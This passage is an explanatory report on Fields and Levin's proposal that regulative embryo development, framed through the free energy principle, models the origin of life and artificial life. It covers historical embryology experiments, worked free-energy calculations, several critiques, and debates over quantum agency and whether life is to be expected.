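# Chris Fields and Michael Levin on regulative development as a model for the origin of life and artificial life

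## The paper and the ideas it starts from

Regulative development is development in which an embryo still reaches its normal form after someone removes, adds or rearranges some of its cells. In *Regulative development as a model for origin of life and artificial life studies* (2022), Chris Fields and Michael Levin carry this old finding about embryos over to two less settled subjects: how life began, and artificial life, the study of life-like systems built in software, machines or chemistry. They propose that a system's environment pushes it towards greater complexity, because this makes its behaviour easier to predict. Their argument has four steps:

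1. A system and its environment exchange information in both directions. This exchange has thermodynamic requirements, and those requirements can generate complexity.
2. In systems far enough from thermal equilibrium, the complexity takes the form of hierarchical computation, in which parts process information in levels.
3. The environment gets better at predicting the system by "engineering" it towards a more complex body, which behaves on a larger scale. Regulative development is then a process that the environment drives, and in which parts come together into a system with predictable behaviour.
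4. Life is thermodynamically favourable, and human engineers who design artificial living systems act as any environment does.

Fields and Levin write that they "show" how the exchange of information can generate complexity, but only "suggest" that life is favourable and that engineers resemble an environment. They also put "engineering" in quotation marks. An environment in their sense is everything outside the system, and it need not have any plans.

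Levin is a professor of biology at Tufts University and directs its Allen Discovery Center. His essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* discusses the limits of formal models of life. Fields, who belongs to the same centre, treats physics as information processing, the opening topic of Gunnar's interview *The Physics of Free Will*. They posted their paper in 2022 on the preprint server PsyArXiv, according to the Levin Lab's *Preprints* page. The journal *Biosystems* published it in July 2023 (volume 229, article 104927), and they cite this version in later work as Fields and Levin (2023).

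An embryo begins as a working cell, but the early Earth had no cells. According to a reader's essay on the preprint, *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, Fields and Levin link embryonic development to the origin of life because they want one physical framework, valid at any scale, for both the growth of an organism from a single cell and self-organisation from scratch. The reader adds that the information needed to organise a body lies partly in its genes and partly in its surroundings, but warns that some of the essay may misread its sources. Fields and Levin make a similar point about molecules in a companion paper, *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?* (2020). Sequence alone does not determine the final shape of most functional RNAs. Many proteins must also help them fold, and those proteins are part of the RNA's environment.

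### Mosaic and regulative embryos

In the late nineteenth century, embryologists disagreed about whether a cell's fate is determined by factors inside the cell or depends on its neighbours. August Weismann developed the first view most fully in 1892. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Biological Development* (2022) explains, he supposed that chromosomes carry "determinants" for the organism's characters, and that each cell division divides them among the daughter cells. In his account, a cell becomes muscle or skin because of the determinants it received, and external conditions cannot guide it. In this kind of development, called mosaic development, each early cell has a fixed fate, so if a cell is lost, the part it would have formed is missing.

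Wilhelm Roux had already looked for such a mosaic in frogs. The textbook *Experimental Embryology* (1909) lists three reasons he expected to find one. Half-formed animals occur in nature, and injuries to an egg correspond to defects in the embryo. Also, in about 80% of a rather small number of eggs, the first division ran along the plane that later separates the animal's left side from its right. If the first two cells are a left half and a right half, killing one of them should leave half a frog.

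Roux tried this with a needle. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, after several days he began heating the needle, inserting it once into one of the two cells and holding it there until a light brown colour appeared. Most of the eggs died outright and a very few developed normally. In a small percentage, only the undamaged cell survived, and the argument depends on these eggs. Memorial University's *Roux experiment* page describes one in which the living side divided normally, folded inwards and produced the usual three cell layers, but then formed only the left side of a frog. Roux called this kind of development "mosaic work", a phrase Sander (1997) discusses in *“Mosaic work” and “assimilating effects” in embryogenesis*, a study of Roux's conclusions.

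Hans Driesch, who had attended two semesters of Weismann's lectures, got the opposite result in 1891. He shook two-cell sea urchin embryos until the cells separated, and each cell grew into a small but complete pluteus, the sea urchin's swimming larva. His 1892 drawings, reproduced in UNSW Embryology's *H. Driesch manipulating blastomeres of sea urchin eggs*, include half-embryos from the eight-cell and sixteen-cell stages that also became complete individuals. Some older embryos that had only partly divided in two became conjoined twins.

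In an experiment that bears more directly on the determinants, Driesch compressed embryos so that their cells divided along abnormal planes and nuclei ended up in different regions than usual. As Oxford University Press' *Further Development 2.2* explains, if division gives each nucleus its own share of determinants, shuffling the nuclei should produce a badly disordered embryo. Driesch got normal larvae, and concluded that a cell's position within the whole roughly determines what it becomes.

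Roux did not accept this as a refutation. He replied that Driesch had injured the cells by shaking them and that cells need some way to heal injuries, so a whole larva might result from repair and be weak evidence about normal development. But in 1910 Jesse Francis McClendon repeated Driesch's result in frogs, the animal Roux had used. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia concludes that the two species do not differ in this respect, and that keeping the cells alive mattered. Roux had left the dead cell attached to the living one, so his experiment showed how half an embryo develops beside a dead half, which is a poor test of what it can do by itself.

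### What "goal" means here

Driesch's embryos reached the same larva from a whole egg, from half of one and from a squashed arrangement of nuclei, whereas a clock cut in half does not run as two smaller clocks. When many starting points lead to the same end, it is tempting to explain the process by its end, and Driesch did so. He had first treated the embryo as a machine, but he later posited "entelechy", a non-material factor that steers development towards its proper form. The historical study *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* is named after this change in his thinking.

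Fields and Levin still describe development as directed toward ends, but without the non-material factor. Their 2020 paper uses the term *target morphology* for the anatomical form that a developing or regenerating body tends to reach from different starting points. They define it as the shape that stops further growth and remodelling once the body reaches it. Reaching this shape is comparable to homeostasis. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a set temperature, runs the heating while the two differ, and then stops. It has a goal in the sense that it returns the room to one state after a disturbance, but it has no foresight. This report uses "goal" only in that sense.

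Fields and Levin also give examples from animals other than sea urchins. Experimenters have produced tadpoles with facial organs in the wrong places, and these largely become normal frogs. A fragment cut from a planarian flatworm regrows into a whole animal. Some embryos form normal bodies even after being cut in half or fused with another embryo.

Under this definition, an experimenter can find a goal by disturbing the body and seeing where it settles. The definition does not explain how cells store the set point or detect that they have reached it, and Fields and Levin acknowledge that nobody fully understands how the small-scale dynamics and the large-scale constraints fit together. They also imagine an observer who records single cells in an embryo and has never heard of development. The cells vary, fail and behave at random to some degree, even when they are genetically identical. They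 think this observer would never guess that the cells reliably produce one anatomy, just as nobody could work out the pressure of a gas from a few of its molecules. The regularity appears only after coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed states with fewer summary states. Since Fields and Levin hold that environments favour predictable systems, the scale at which an environment makes predictions will matter a good deal.

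### The free energy principle

Fields and Levin take their mathematics from the free energy principle (FEP). The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it as a theory of the brain, and he and others later extended it to physical systems in general. According to the FEP, any system that stays distinct from its environment behaves as if it minimises a quantity called variational free energy (VFE). Levin had already helped bring the principle into developmental biology. In *Knowing one's place* (2015), Friston, Levin and colleagues used it to model cells that assemble themselves into a body because they share one model of what the body should look like.

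In a later paper, *Life, its origin, and its distribution* (2025), Fields and Levin state the principle in what they call an "obviously tautological form": a system that remains distinguishable from its environment must behave in a way that keeps it distinguishable. Nothing about embryos follows from this statement alone, because the principle gets its content from the mathematical definitions of "distinguishable".

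The first definition is of the *Markov blanket*, the set of boundary states through which all influence between a system and its environment passes. A bacterium's blanket would include its receptors, through which the surroundings affect the interior, and the motors that drive its flagella, through which the interior affects the surroundings. Given the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside are statistically independent, so someone who knew the blanket's state would learn nothing more about the interior by looking at the water around the cell. A blanket need not be a membrane or have a location in ordinary space. Fields and Levin give the example of a gene regulatory network, whose boundary lies in a space of molecular concentrations.

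A *generative model* is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce the inputs a system receives. It combines a prior, which gives the probability of each cause before any input arrives, with a likelihood, which gives the probability of each input under each cause. *The Free Energy Principle drives neuromorphic development* (Fields, Friston and colleagues, 2022) derives the model from the system's steady state, a condition in which energy keeps flowing through the system while the probability of finding it in any particular state stays the same. A bacterium can therefore have a generative model without containing any explicit formulas. States that the system often occupies are probable under the model, and the system tends to return to them after a disturbance. This links the free energy principle to embryos, because a target morphology can be described as a region of high probability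 to which the body returns.

VFE measures how badly a system's current beliefs handle its current input. Fields and colleagues write it in several equivalent ways, one of which is complexity minus accuracy:

F = KL[q(η)||p(η)] − E_q[ln p(b|η)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- η is the hidden state of the environment, and b is the state of the blanket, which includes whatever the system senses.
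- p(η) is the prior probability of a hidden state, and p(b|η) is the likelihood of b if the hidden state is η.
- q(η) is the system's belief, meaning the probabilities that its internal states encode for the hidden states.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. KL[q||p] is the sum of q ln(q/p) over all hidden states. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.
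- E_q is an average over hidden states, each weighted by q.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which makes the unit of F the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits.

The first term, complexity, is how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second, accuracy, is high when the belief gives high probability to states that would have made the input likely. F is therefore low when the belief explains the input without moving further than it has to. Despite its name, F is different from thermodynamic free energy, the energy available to do work. A system must take thermodynamic free energy from its environment to process any information, and the argument about complexity uses both quantities.

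A small example shows the trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Suppose the environment is in one of two equally likely states, A or B, and a sensor that reports the true state 90% of the time reads "A". If the system ignores the reading and stays at 50/50, its belief doesn't change, so complexity is zero. Accuracy is 0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1 ≈ −1.20, which gives F ≈ 1.20 nats. If the system instead moves to 90% for A and 10% for B, complexity rises to 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368, but accuracy improves to 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325, and F falls to about 0.69. If it becomes completely certain of A, complexity is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and accuracy is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, so F rises again to about 0.80.

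No belief does better than 90/10, and a rearrangement of the formula explains why:

F = KL[q(η)||p(η|b)] − ln p(b)

Here p(η|b) is the correct belief after the reading by Bayes' rule, in this case 90/10. When q matches it, the divergence is zero and VFE equals −ln p(b), the *surprisal* of the reading, which is larger for less probable readings. The sensor reads "A" half the time, so the surprisal of that reading is −ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. VFE is thus an upper bound on the surprisal of a system's inputs under its own model, and good inference brings VFE down to the surprisal.

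Fields and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can change. Inference changes its current states, and with them its beliefs about the present. Learning changes the strength of its internal connections, and model selection changes its structure. Fields and colleagues count the shape of a body as structure. On this view, a body plan is a model of the surroundings, which the system can improve by growing differently.

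A system can also lower surprisal by acting to change what its sensor detects. Suppose something outside the system holds A in place, so that A now occurs 90% of the time, and the system has learned this. The same sensor then reads "A" 82% of the time, and the average surprisal of a reading drops from 0.69 to about 0.47 nats, although the sensor is no more accurate than before. Fields and colleagues stress that the formalism is symmetric, since the environment has its own internal states on the other side of the same blanket, and the system's states are hidden from it. An environment that behaves as the principle describes would therefore lower its own VFE by making an organism more regular.

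## How an environment is said to build complexity

Even if an environment lowers its own VFE by making an organism more regular, Fields and Levin still have to explain why regular behaviour should come from a more complex body when a simpler one might be just as regular. The formal steps described here come from companion papers they wrote together or with co-authors. The regulative development paper itself makes the concluding claim that the environment does the assembling.

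### Two parts of an isolated whole

In their 2025 paper, Fields and Levin start with U, a collection of physical parts large enough to count as isolated. They divide it into a system S and an environment E, which is everything in U other than S, so each has exactly one partner. They write the dynamics of the whole as a sum:

H_U = H_S + H_E + H_SE

Each H is a Hamiltonian, the operator that represents energy in quantum theory and determines how a state changes over time. H_S describes the system's internal processes, H_E the environment's, and H_SE the exchange between them. Nothing outside U can add or remove energy, so Fields and Levin set H_U to zero, which gives H_S + H_E = −H_SE. For example, if the internal energy of S rises by 3 units and that of E falls by 4, the interaction energy must rise by 1. They conclude that if the internal processes on both sides stay within bounds, the exchange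 does too.

Isolation only keeps the total energy constant. Read as a strict identity between operators, the equation would rule out any interaction between S and E, because a term that acts only on S plus a term that acts only on E cannot couple the two. It works better as an energy budget. Most of the argument depends on two further conditions. S and E must both be large enough to have internal states that the exchange does not directly affect, and the coupling between them must be sparse. Each side then has its own dynamics, which Fields and Levin treat as a generative model of the exchange. An environment "predicts" a system in the sense that its internal processes keep the exchange within the range where the two remain distinct.

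These conditions apply equally to both sides. Fields and colleagues compare them to a generative adversarial network, a machine-learning method in which two networks train against each other. Each side's internal states are hidden from the other, so S detects an object as a cluster of correlated bits on the boundary. By the same reasoning, an environment detects an organism's parts only through correlations there.

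A system and its environment can have the same formal role but very different capacities. Sánchez-Cañizares (2021), in *The Free Energy Principle*, notes that the environment typically has many more degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the system. Most of an ocean, for example, does not respond to one bacterium. The two sides can also become predictable to each other through changes in either or both. The symmetry therefore lets Fields and Levin describe a pond as predicting a tadpole, but it does not show that the pond shapes the tadpole.

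Sánchez-Cañizares also points out that the FEP starts by assuming a Markov blanket, and that where scientists draw the line between system and environment depends partly on practical choices. He considers this acceptable in a scientific theory, but he objects to "Markovian Monism", a philosophical interpretation by the FEP's proponents, because it derives a division between a system and its world from one already assumed.

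The assumption matters more for the origin of life, where the boundary itself had to originate. Fields and Levin recognised this in 2020, when they wrote that a blanket is a set of states, so the key question is why physical boundaries such as membranes should emerge. They suggested that the main problem for early protocells may have been finding a chemistry that could regenerate a boundary.

### The cost of a prediction

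The thermodynamic free energy that a system needs to process information must cross the same boundary as its data. Fields and colleagues divide this boundary into an informative sector, which carries data, and an uninformative sector, through which the system takes in free energy and gets rid of waste heat. A computer keeps the two strictly apart, with data ports for one and a power supply for the other. Organisms separate them less rigidly. For a bacterium, a sugar molecule can be both food and a signal that more sugar is nearby.

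Prediction uses energy because a system has to record earlier inputs and compare them with new ones, which means overwriting memory. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 310 K, about human body temperature, this is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A system with little energy therefore has to trade the precision of its stored probabilities against their predictive value.

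This establishes that prediction takes energy, but that is also a reason to predict less. Scarce energy might favour a system that remembers almost nothing. Landauer's figure is also only a minimum. Fields and colleagues acknowledge that conventional computers use most of their energy reading and writing connection weights, so a simpler model does not automatically save much energy.

### Why layers help

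Fields and colleagues try to show that, under certain conditions, a layered body is the best use of limited free energy. Their main assumptions are that the informative sector varies from place to place, so that there is structure to find, and that the available free energy allows only a few cycles of classical computation on each bit. They also let the system change shape, so that it can sample different places on the boundary.

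Such a system does best if it ignores most of the boundary and processes only the patches whose bits have high mutual information, meaning that some of the bits are highly informative about the others. It can then summarise each patch and look for relations between the summaries. Suppose a cell has two clusters of eight receptors, and each receptor is either on or off. The clusters have 256 × 256 = 65,536 joint patterns. If the cell records only whether most receptors in each cluster are on (counting a tie as off), it has only four combinations to track. It loses the record of which receptors responded, but it has few enough combinations to learn whether activity in one cluster predicts activity in the other. In general, coarse-graining is worthwhile when the higher level gains more predictive power than the lower level loses.

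Fields and colleagues call this *tomographic* measurement, by analogy with PET scanners, which reconstruct a brain from a series of flat images. Their system measures separate "slices" of the boundary's state, and each higher level combines the results into a fuller reconstruction. Their main example is the neuron, whose dendrites (the branches that receive signals) combine inputs at branch points through operations such as AND and XOR. Signals from distant branches arrive later and weaker, so the shape of the dendritic tree affects what the neuron computes, although the neuron has no representation of that shape.

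Fields and Levin identify a good design, but do not show whether a system would find it or how quickly. The paper contains no simulation. Its conclusion also depends on its assumptions, because extra layers would have nothing to detect in uniform surroundings.

A bigger difficulty is that the layers in this argument help the *system* predict its *environment*. Swapping S and E in the 2022 result therefore gives an environment that becomes layered to predict its organism. To get a layered organism in the regulative development paper, Fields and Levin instead need the environment to act on the organism and make it easier to predict.

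### One hundred parts

This is the step that Fields and Levin call "engineering", in which the environment assembles parts into a larger and more predictable whole.

A simple calculation shows the appeal of the idea. A system of 100 independent parts, each equally likely to be up or down, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so there are 100 bits of uncertainty about its current arrangement. If the parts are bound so that they always move together, only two arrangements remain, all up or all down, and the uncertainty falls to 1 bit. Each part alone is as uncertain as before, but it now carries information about all the others. If the parts instead form ten independent blocks of ten, with the parts in each block moving together, the uncertainty is 10 bits.

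The bound parts are more organised and their joint behaviour is simpler, so organisation and predictability can increase together. (This kind of complexity differs from the complexity term in VFE.) In their 2020 paper, Fields and Levin suggested that evolution moves towards larger scales more than towards complexity as such. In their view, large-scale dynamics repeat small-scale dynamics with bigger components, and the whole becomes more complex because it contains more levels.

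However, this result depends on what the environment detects. Suppose it responds only to whether few, about half or nearly all of the parts are up. With 100 independent parts, the number that are up falls between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time, so the environment can predict "about half" and almost always be right. Once the parts are bound, either all or none are up, with equal probability, so its predictions are right only half the time. An environment that detects only averages, as a pressure gauge does, therefore gains no predictive advantage from the larger unit.

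### The inert lump

Even if an environment tracks every part, an inert object is more predictable to it than any organism. If all 100 parts are stuck in the "up" position, the uncertainty is 0 bits. A preference for predictability therefore does not by itself favour life. Critics of the free energy principle (FEP) have long raised a related puzzle called the dark-room problem, in which an animal that only wanted to avoid surprise could find a dark room and stay there.

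The theory allows two replies. The first is that system and environment must remain separate. Fields and colleagues hold that if prediction were perfect, with VFE at zero, the two would no longer be distinct. But a boulder is very predictable and still distinct from the air around it, so this requirement does not rule out dull objects.

The stronger reply appeals to continued exchange between system and environment. In their 2025 paper, Fields and Levin require enough free energy to flow between the two to power the internal processes of both, so a lump that exchanges nothing does not qualify. Their claim about hierarchical computation likewise covers only systems far enough from thermal equilibrium.

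This reply excludes the lump by restricting the question to systems already kept out of equilibrium. But it still admits many nonliving systems, such as a steadily burning flame, which consumes fuel, gives off heat and behaves quite regularly. Fields and Levin count rocks as minimal cases of the systems the FEP describes, so the principle does not rule out uninteresting systems either.

In an environment with frequent disturbances, something that repairs itself could be more predictable over time than something that doesn't. Suppose a disturbance knocks ten parts loose from the bound block. Those ten now vary independently while the other ninety still move together, so the uncertainty rises from 1 bit to 11. If the block recaptures its loose parts, the uncertainty returns to 1 bit, much as a regulative embryo returns to its normal form. But repair uses energy, and hard materials such as granite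 survive many storms without it. For the argument to favour life, Fields and Levin would need to specify conditions in which repair keeps something more predictable than hardness does. These conditions would depend on the chemistry and on the kinds of disturbance.

### Does the embryo or the environment hold the target?

In *Knowing one's place*, the 2015 simulation that Levin helped to design, each cell contained a description of the final form. Friston and colleagues placed eight identical cells at one point on a flat surface and gave each the same generative model. The model listed the eight places in a simple body with a head, a middle and a tail, along with the chemical signals that a cell in each place should release and detect. It did not specify which cell belonged in which place.

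Each cell infers its place from its neighbours' signals, but the neighbours cannot send the right signals until they have found their own places. Friston and colleagues had each cell reduce its variational free energy (VFE) by updating its beliefs, moving along chemical gradients and changing what it released. Total VFE is lowest when every cell occupies a different place and has identified it correctly.

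Over 32 time steps, each representing several minutes, the cells spread out and then took on different types at about the eighth step. Free energy rose briefly at the start and then dropped sharply. The result was close to the target, but when Friston and colleagues stopped the run, the identities of some cells were still slightly ambiguous between head and middle, or between middle and tail.

They also ran a version of the embryologists' cutting experiments. After eight steps they divided the embryo in two, duplicated the cells in each half and let the halves develop separately. Both reorganised towards a whole body, though the head half took longer. Other changes produced deformities. When the cells were less sensitive to the signal that head cells release, the head was smaller. When they barely responded to a gradient imposed from outside, they did not settle into stable identities.

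The simulation shows that a shared model can be enough for self-assembly, but not where such a model comes from, because Friston and colleagues chose the target and wrote it into every cell. They describe their generative model as fairly arbitrary. Ten years later, Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2025) reran the simulation in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* under the heading "Empirical validation", again with a target they had chosen. Neither version used measurements from real embryos.

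The simulation fits an environment-driven account at the scale of a single cell, because the other seven cells are part of that cell's environment and their signals guide it to its place. For the embryo as a whole, the environment supplies only the outside gradient, which orients the body and makes assembly more reliable in larger groups but contains no description of a head. Likewise, a frog's egg and a newt's egg in the same pond become a frog and a newt, so the difference between the two targets must come from the eggs.

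Real animals also show that genes alone do not determine the target. Fields and Levin cite planarian flatworms that kept the same form over 20 years of asexual reproduction, although mutations had altered the proteins encoded by 74% of their predicted genes. Conversely, a change to the worms' bioelectric state can produce two-headed animals that pass on this form without genetic change. Experimenters can thus change the target from outside, but the body maintains it afterwards.

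### A target for evolution

The environment more plausibly shaped the target over evolutionary time, since natural selection determines which eggs exist. In *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?*, Fields and Levin treat all life since its last universal common ancestor as one continuous cell lineage, and evolution as that lineage's development. They ask whether evolution would, from other starting points, again reach major transitions such as the merging of cells into more complex cells, the rise of multicellular bodies and the formation of social groups.

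In the mechanism Fields and Levin propose, a cell faces less uncertainty if it stays close to other cells, which are often more predictable than open water, particularly if they signal their states. They think that a variable environment and cells able to exchange information are enough to start the process. They also propose that reproductive cells protect themselves from difficult surroundings by building bodies out of offspring that cannot reproduce. The fraction of cells that reproduce is about 30% in asexual planarians, about 5% in the roundworm *C. elegans*, and far below 1% in insects and vertebrates.

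In this account, cells form groups because grouping helps them predict their surroundings. In the later paper, the environment assembles parts in order to predict the result. Both could happen at once, but evidence that grouping helps cells does not show that the environment benefits from the grouping or causes it.

The historical evidence is also thin. Fields and Levin note that layered microbial mats appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, soon after the common ancestor, as they would expect if cells readily form groups. But evolution on Earth has run only once, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that small accidents could have produced an entirely different outcome. Embryologists know that a frog is a reliable outcome because they can watch thousands of frogs develop. As a partial substitute, Fields and Levin propose evolving populations of bacteria and yeast repeatedly and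 counting how often the same kinds of organisation appear.

### How much the free energy principle explains

Because the FEP applies to anything that persists, critics doubt that it can explain why one thing persists and another doesn't. Its defenders concede part of this. Friston and colleagues (2025) say that one step in their derivation rests on a "near-tautology", namely that a system is in its average state on average. They compare the FEP to the principle of least action in physics, a general rule from which scientists build specific models. Experiments can test those models, even if they cannot test the principle. The eight-cell model, for instance, predicts what happens when cells lose sensitivity to a particular signal.

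They also say that a system need not literally perform inference, only behave *as if* it did, just as a thrown ball follows its path without calculating it. This answers critics who accuse them of mistaking a model for the thing it describes, but it weakens the idea of an environment that engineers its organisms. If "the environment predicts the embryo" is only a useful description of the dynamics, the prediction cannot cause the embryo to change. The cause has to be physical, such as natural selection, chemical signals or the forces that hold cells together, and biologists would have to show in each case that it favours predictable wholes.

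Stability raises a similar problem. Friston and colleagues reverse the usual explanation by saying that an object is stable because it persists. This is a legitimate description of something that already lasts, but it cannot explain how the thing came to last. Sánchez-Cañizares adds that it is controversial whether one steady state can cover a system's whole lifespan. Embryos are an obvious difficulty, since they keep changing form until they approach the adult state. The philosopher Kathryn Nave develops the criticism at length in her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025), arguing that the FEP presupposes a kind of stability that living things, which must constantly rebuild themselves, do not have.

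Friston and colleagues can reply that much of the theory also applies to paths through time, so development would be a typical path instead of a fixed state. This suits a frog embryo, because many earlier frogs have followed the same path, but the first cells had no ancestors whose development could have made any path typical.

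## Whether life is to be expected

Fields and Levin conclude from their argument about environments that life is "thermodynamically favorable". In chemistry, a process is thermodynamically favourable if it increases the total entropy of a system and its surroundings. Organisms meet this condition even though they build ordered bodies, because the heat and waste they release add more entropy than building the bodies removes. But a favourable process may still be very slow. Sugar's reaction with the oxygen in air is favourable, for example, yet a bowl of sugar can sit in a cupboard for years.

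The conclusion could therefore mean at least three things:

- **Physics permits life.** Ordered bodies that maintain themselves are consistent with the laws of thermodynamics, as long as energy keeps flowing through them.
- **Life is probable given suitable conditions.** On a planet with the right chemistry and energy supply, living things will usually appear in the time available.
- **Life is a matter of degree.** Everything that persists is alive to some extent, so life needs no special beginning.

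The argument supports the claim that physics permits life, which nobody doubts, but it does not show that life is probable. Fields and Levin state a condition, that the system be far enough from thermal equilibrium, but they would also have to show how often such systems come to life and how long this takes. Their premises lead most directly to the view that life is a matter of degree, because the free energy principle applies to anything that stays distinct from its environment.

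Most researchers treat the origin of life as a chemistry problem. In their 2025 paper, Fields and Levin describe the task as explaining how the right molecules came together in a compartment and started an autocatalytic process, in which molecules help make more of each other. That process then had to maintain both the molecules and the compartment.

In *Towards an evolutionary theory of the origin of life*, the chemists Pascal, Pross and Sutherland (2013) start from the idea that a sudden jump from lifeless matter to anything like a modern organism would be highly unlikely. They propose a series of intermediate stages with "dynamic kinetic stability", the stability of a population whose members reproduce fast enough to replace those that break down. Like Fields and Levin, they require conditions far from equilibrium, but in their account systems persist because they reproduce.

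*Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics* (Sawada, Daigaku and Toma, 2025) reviews another thermodynamic argument, that systems far from equilibrium tend towards states that produce entropy as fast as possible. It describes a critical concentration of polymers (long chain molecules) above which entropy production must grow exponentially. Chemists could compare such a threshold with estimates for ponds on the early Earth, but Fields and Levin's 2025 paper offers no comparable quantity.

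### From particles to agents

Fields and Levin argue in their paper on regulative development that the origin of life is primarily a problem for cognitive science. They want to know what level or type of cognition makes it meaningful to call a system alive. They use the free energy principle to describe every persistent system as making inferences, and a theorem by the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen to describe every physical system as an agent.

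In *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen (2008) consider two experimenters, far apart, who each measure one of a pair of linked particles. They prove that if the experimenters' choices of what to measure are not a function of the past, then the particles' responses are not a function of the past either. The proof uses 33 measurement directions for which no set of responses fixed in advance could agree with quantum theory.

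Fields and Levin say this version of the theorem no longer has the "if", but one of its three axioms still states that the experimenters can choose freely. Kochen's *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) gives a later version, which he calls unconditional, where a computer could replace the experimenter by working through the measurements in a set order. This version is closer to what Fields and Levin need than the one they cite.

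Fields and Levin call a system "agentic" if nobody could predict its behaviour from local causes, even in principle. Pure chance would satisfy this definition. In *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009) show that the free will theorem excludes only deterministic models. In one of their counterexamples, the first particle produces each of its three possible results a third of the time, whatever the distant experimenter measures. This model satisfies all three of the theorem's axioms, although nothing in it makes a choice.

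Fields and Levin anticipate this objection and reply that even randomness gives a system "a degree of autonomy", which evolution or engineering can build up into higher forms of intelligence. Conway and Kochen deny that the particles' freedom is mere randomness, because the two particles' responses are correlated. But they conclude that the two particles decide jointly, so a single particle is a poor candidate for an agent. *Quantum Mechanics* (2010) distinguishes the active freedom of experimenters, who choose independently, from the passive freedom of particles.

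Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set a higher standard for agency. Their agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. For example, someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus has to take in the weather forecast and then use that same information to imagine each option. Both steps require copying, and quantum theory forbids copying an unknown quantum state. They conclude that a purely quantum system cannot be an agent, and that even with unlimited copies it could not reliably select the best action.

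Fields and Levin attribute the unpredictability in the Conway–Kochen theorem to a lack of local information, which they say also underlies the ban on copying. They therefore see the beginning of agency in a feature of quantum systems that Adlam and colleagues consider an obstacle to it.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an agent. Adlam and colleagues accept that other fields may need looser concepts, such as Levin's, under which even a memory that preserves itself is an agent. But unpredictability alone does not help a system pursue anything. A bacterium swimming towards sugar looks more like an agent than a decaying atom does because its movement depends reliably on where the sugar is. And if every electron is an agent, the theorem cannot explain why some collections of matter became cells and others did not.

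### Pebbles, cells and usefulness

Fields and Levin accept that their account covers almost everything. They consider electrons and rocks "negligibly cognitive", and macromolecules and cells significantly cognitive, because these show error correction, learning and memory. They find no sharp boundary separating cognitive systems from merely physical ones or from living ones. They also ask whether life had a single origin, at the Big Bang.

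Their discussion of the Drake equation shows which sense of "favourable" they mean. The equation estimates the number of detectable extraterrestrial civilisations, and one of its factors is the fraction of suitable planets on which life develops. If life is probable given suitable conditions, this fraction should be high. Fields and Levin do not estimate it. They infer that there are very many intelligent systems beyond Earth, but this follows from their broad view of what counts as intelligent.

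van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, set out the main objection to such a broad principle. A pebble has a Markov blanket too. Its minerals are the internal states, pressure and temperature act on its surface, and it gives off heat. By the FEP's own mathematics, the pebble behaves as if it were performing Bayesian inference. A principle that applies equally to pebbles and organisms does not seem to say anything specific about life.

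Van Es and Kirchhoff point out that a shingle beach contains many different pebbles, each responding in its own way to water and weather. A large enough beach could have as much internal variety as a bacterium, which weakens the possible reply that organisms have a much wider range of internal states.

Their own repair adds a requirement called autonomy. The processes in a system must form a closed network, in which each sustains another and is sustained by another. They must also be precarious, meaning that each would stop without this support. In a cell, metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane allows control over what enters and leaves, and this exchange feeds metabolism. A pebble has no such loop. Flowing water moves it and other stones wear it down, but the wear does not keep the water flowing.

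This is a better test than persistence, although it may still count some non-living things as alive. In a candle flame, heat vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. This loop is closed and certainly precarious. A cell also builds its own boundary, which a flame does not. If life requires any of these features, showing that persistent systems are to be expected does not show that living ones are.

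Fields and Levin reply that the boundary of life should depend on usefulness. In their view, scientists should revise categories such as "living" and "cognitive" as they learn more, and judge a term by what it helps them do. If methods from behavioural science help an experimenter predict or control a network of genes, calling the network cognitive is useful. By contrast, they say it is not useful to treat patterns on the scale of the Solar System as messages. They also question the usual reasons for denying that computers are alive, since viruses need outside machinery to reproduce and many domestic animals depend on people for survival and reproduction.

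This is a reasonable way to handle borderline cases, but it makes the claim that life is favourable harder to assess, because nobody can say how probable life is without first deciding what counts as life. For research on the early Earth, the most useful category is probably things that, unlike pebbles, reproduce and pass on variations, because natural selection can start to work on them.

### Why copy yourself?

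Fields and Levin acknowledge that the FEP does not require reproduction. They compare the principle with a proposed definition of life that has four "pillars": dissipation (using up free energy), homeostasis, learning and autocatalytic reproduction. They derive the first three from the FEP, though some systems show them only in a minimal form. They also say that any bounded system that persists while interacting with its environment must be autocatalytic, but here "autocatalytic" can only mean that the system keeps itself going.

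Fields and Levin nevertheless consider reproduction a natural strategy, because a system that places a copy of itself in its environment typically makes that environment more predictable. This resembles their argument that other cells are more predictable neighbours than open water. The benefit is plausible for cells that can already divide, but it does not explain how anything first became able to copy itself. Offspring also compete for the same food, which could make the surroundings less stable. Finally, their main argument requires a gain in predictability for the environment, but here the organism gains it.

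### Replicators in simulated soups

Simulations can show how often replicators arise without a designer, at least in artificial chemistries. *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) uses a standard model called GARD as its "soup". Clusters of molecules drawn from 100 types grow by taking in more molecules, and some types speed up the uptake of others. Each cluster starts with 40 molecules and splits at 80, and the simulation follows one half after each split, for 100 generations. A cluster counts as a self-replicator while it keeps returning to a similar composition.

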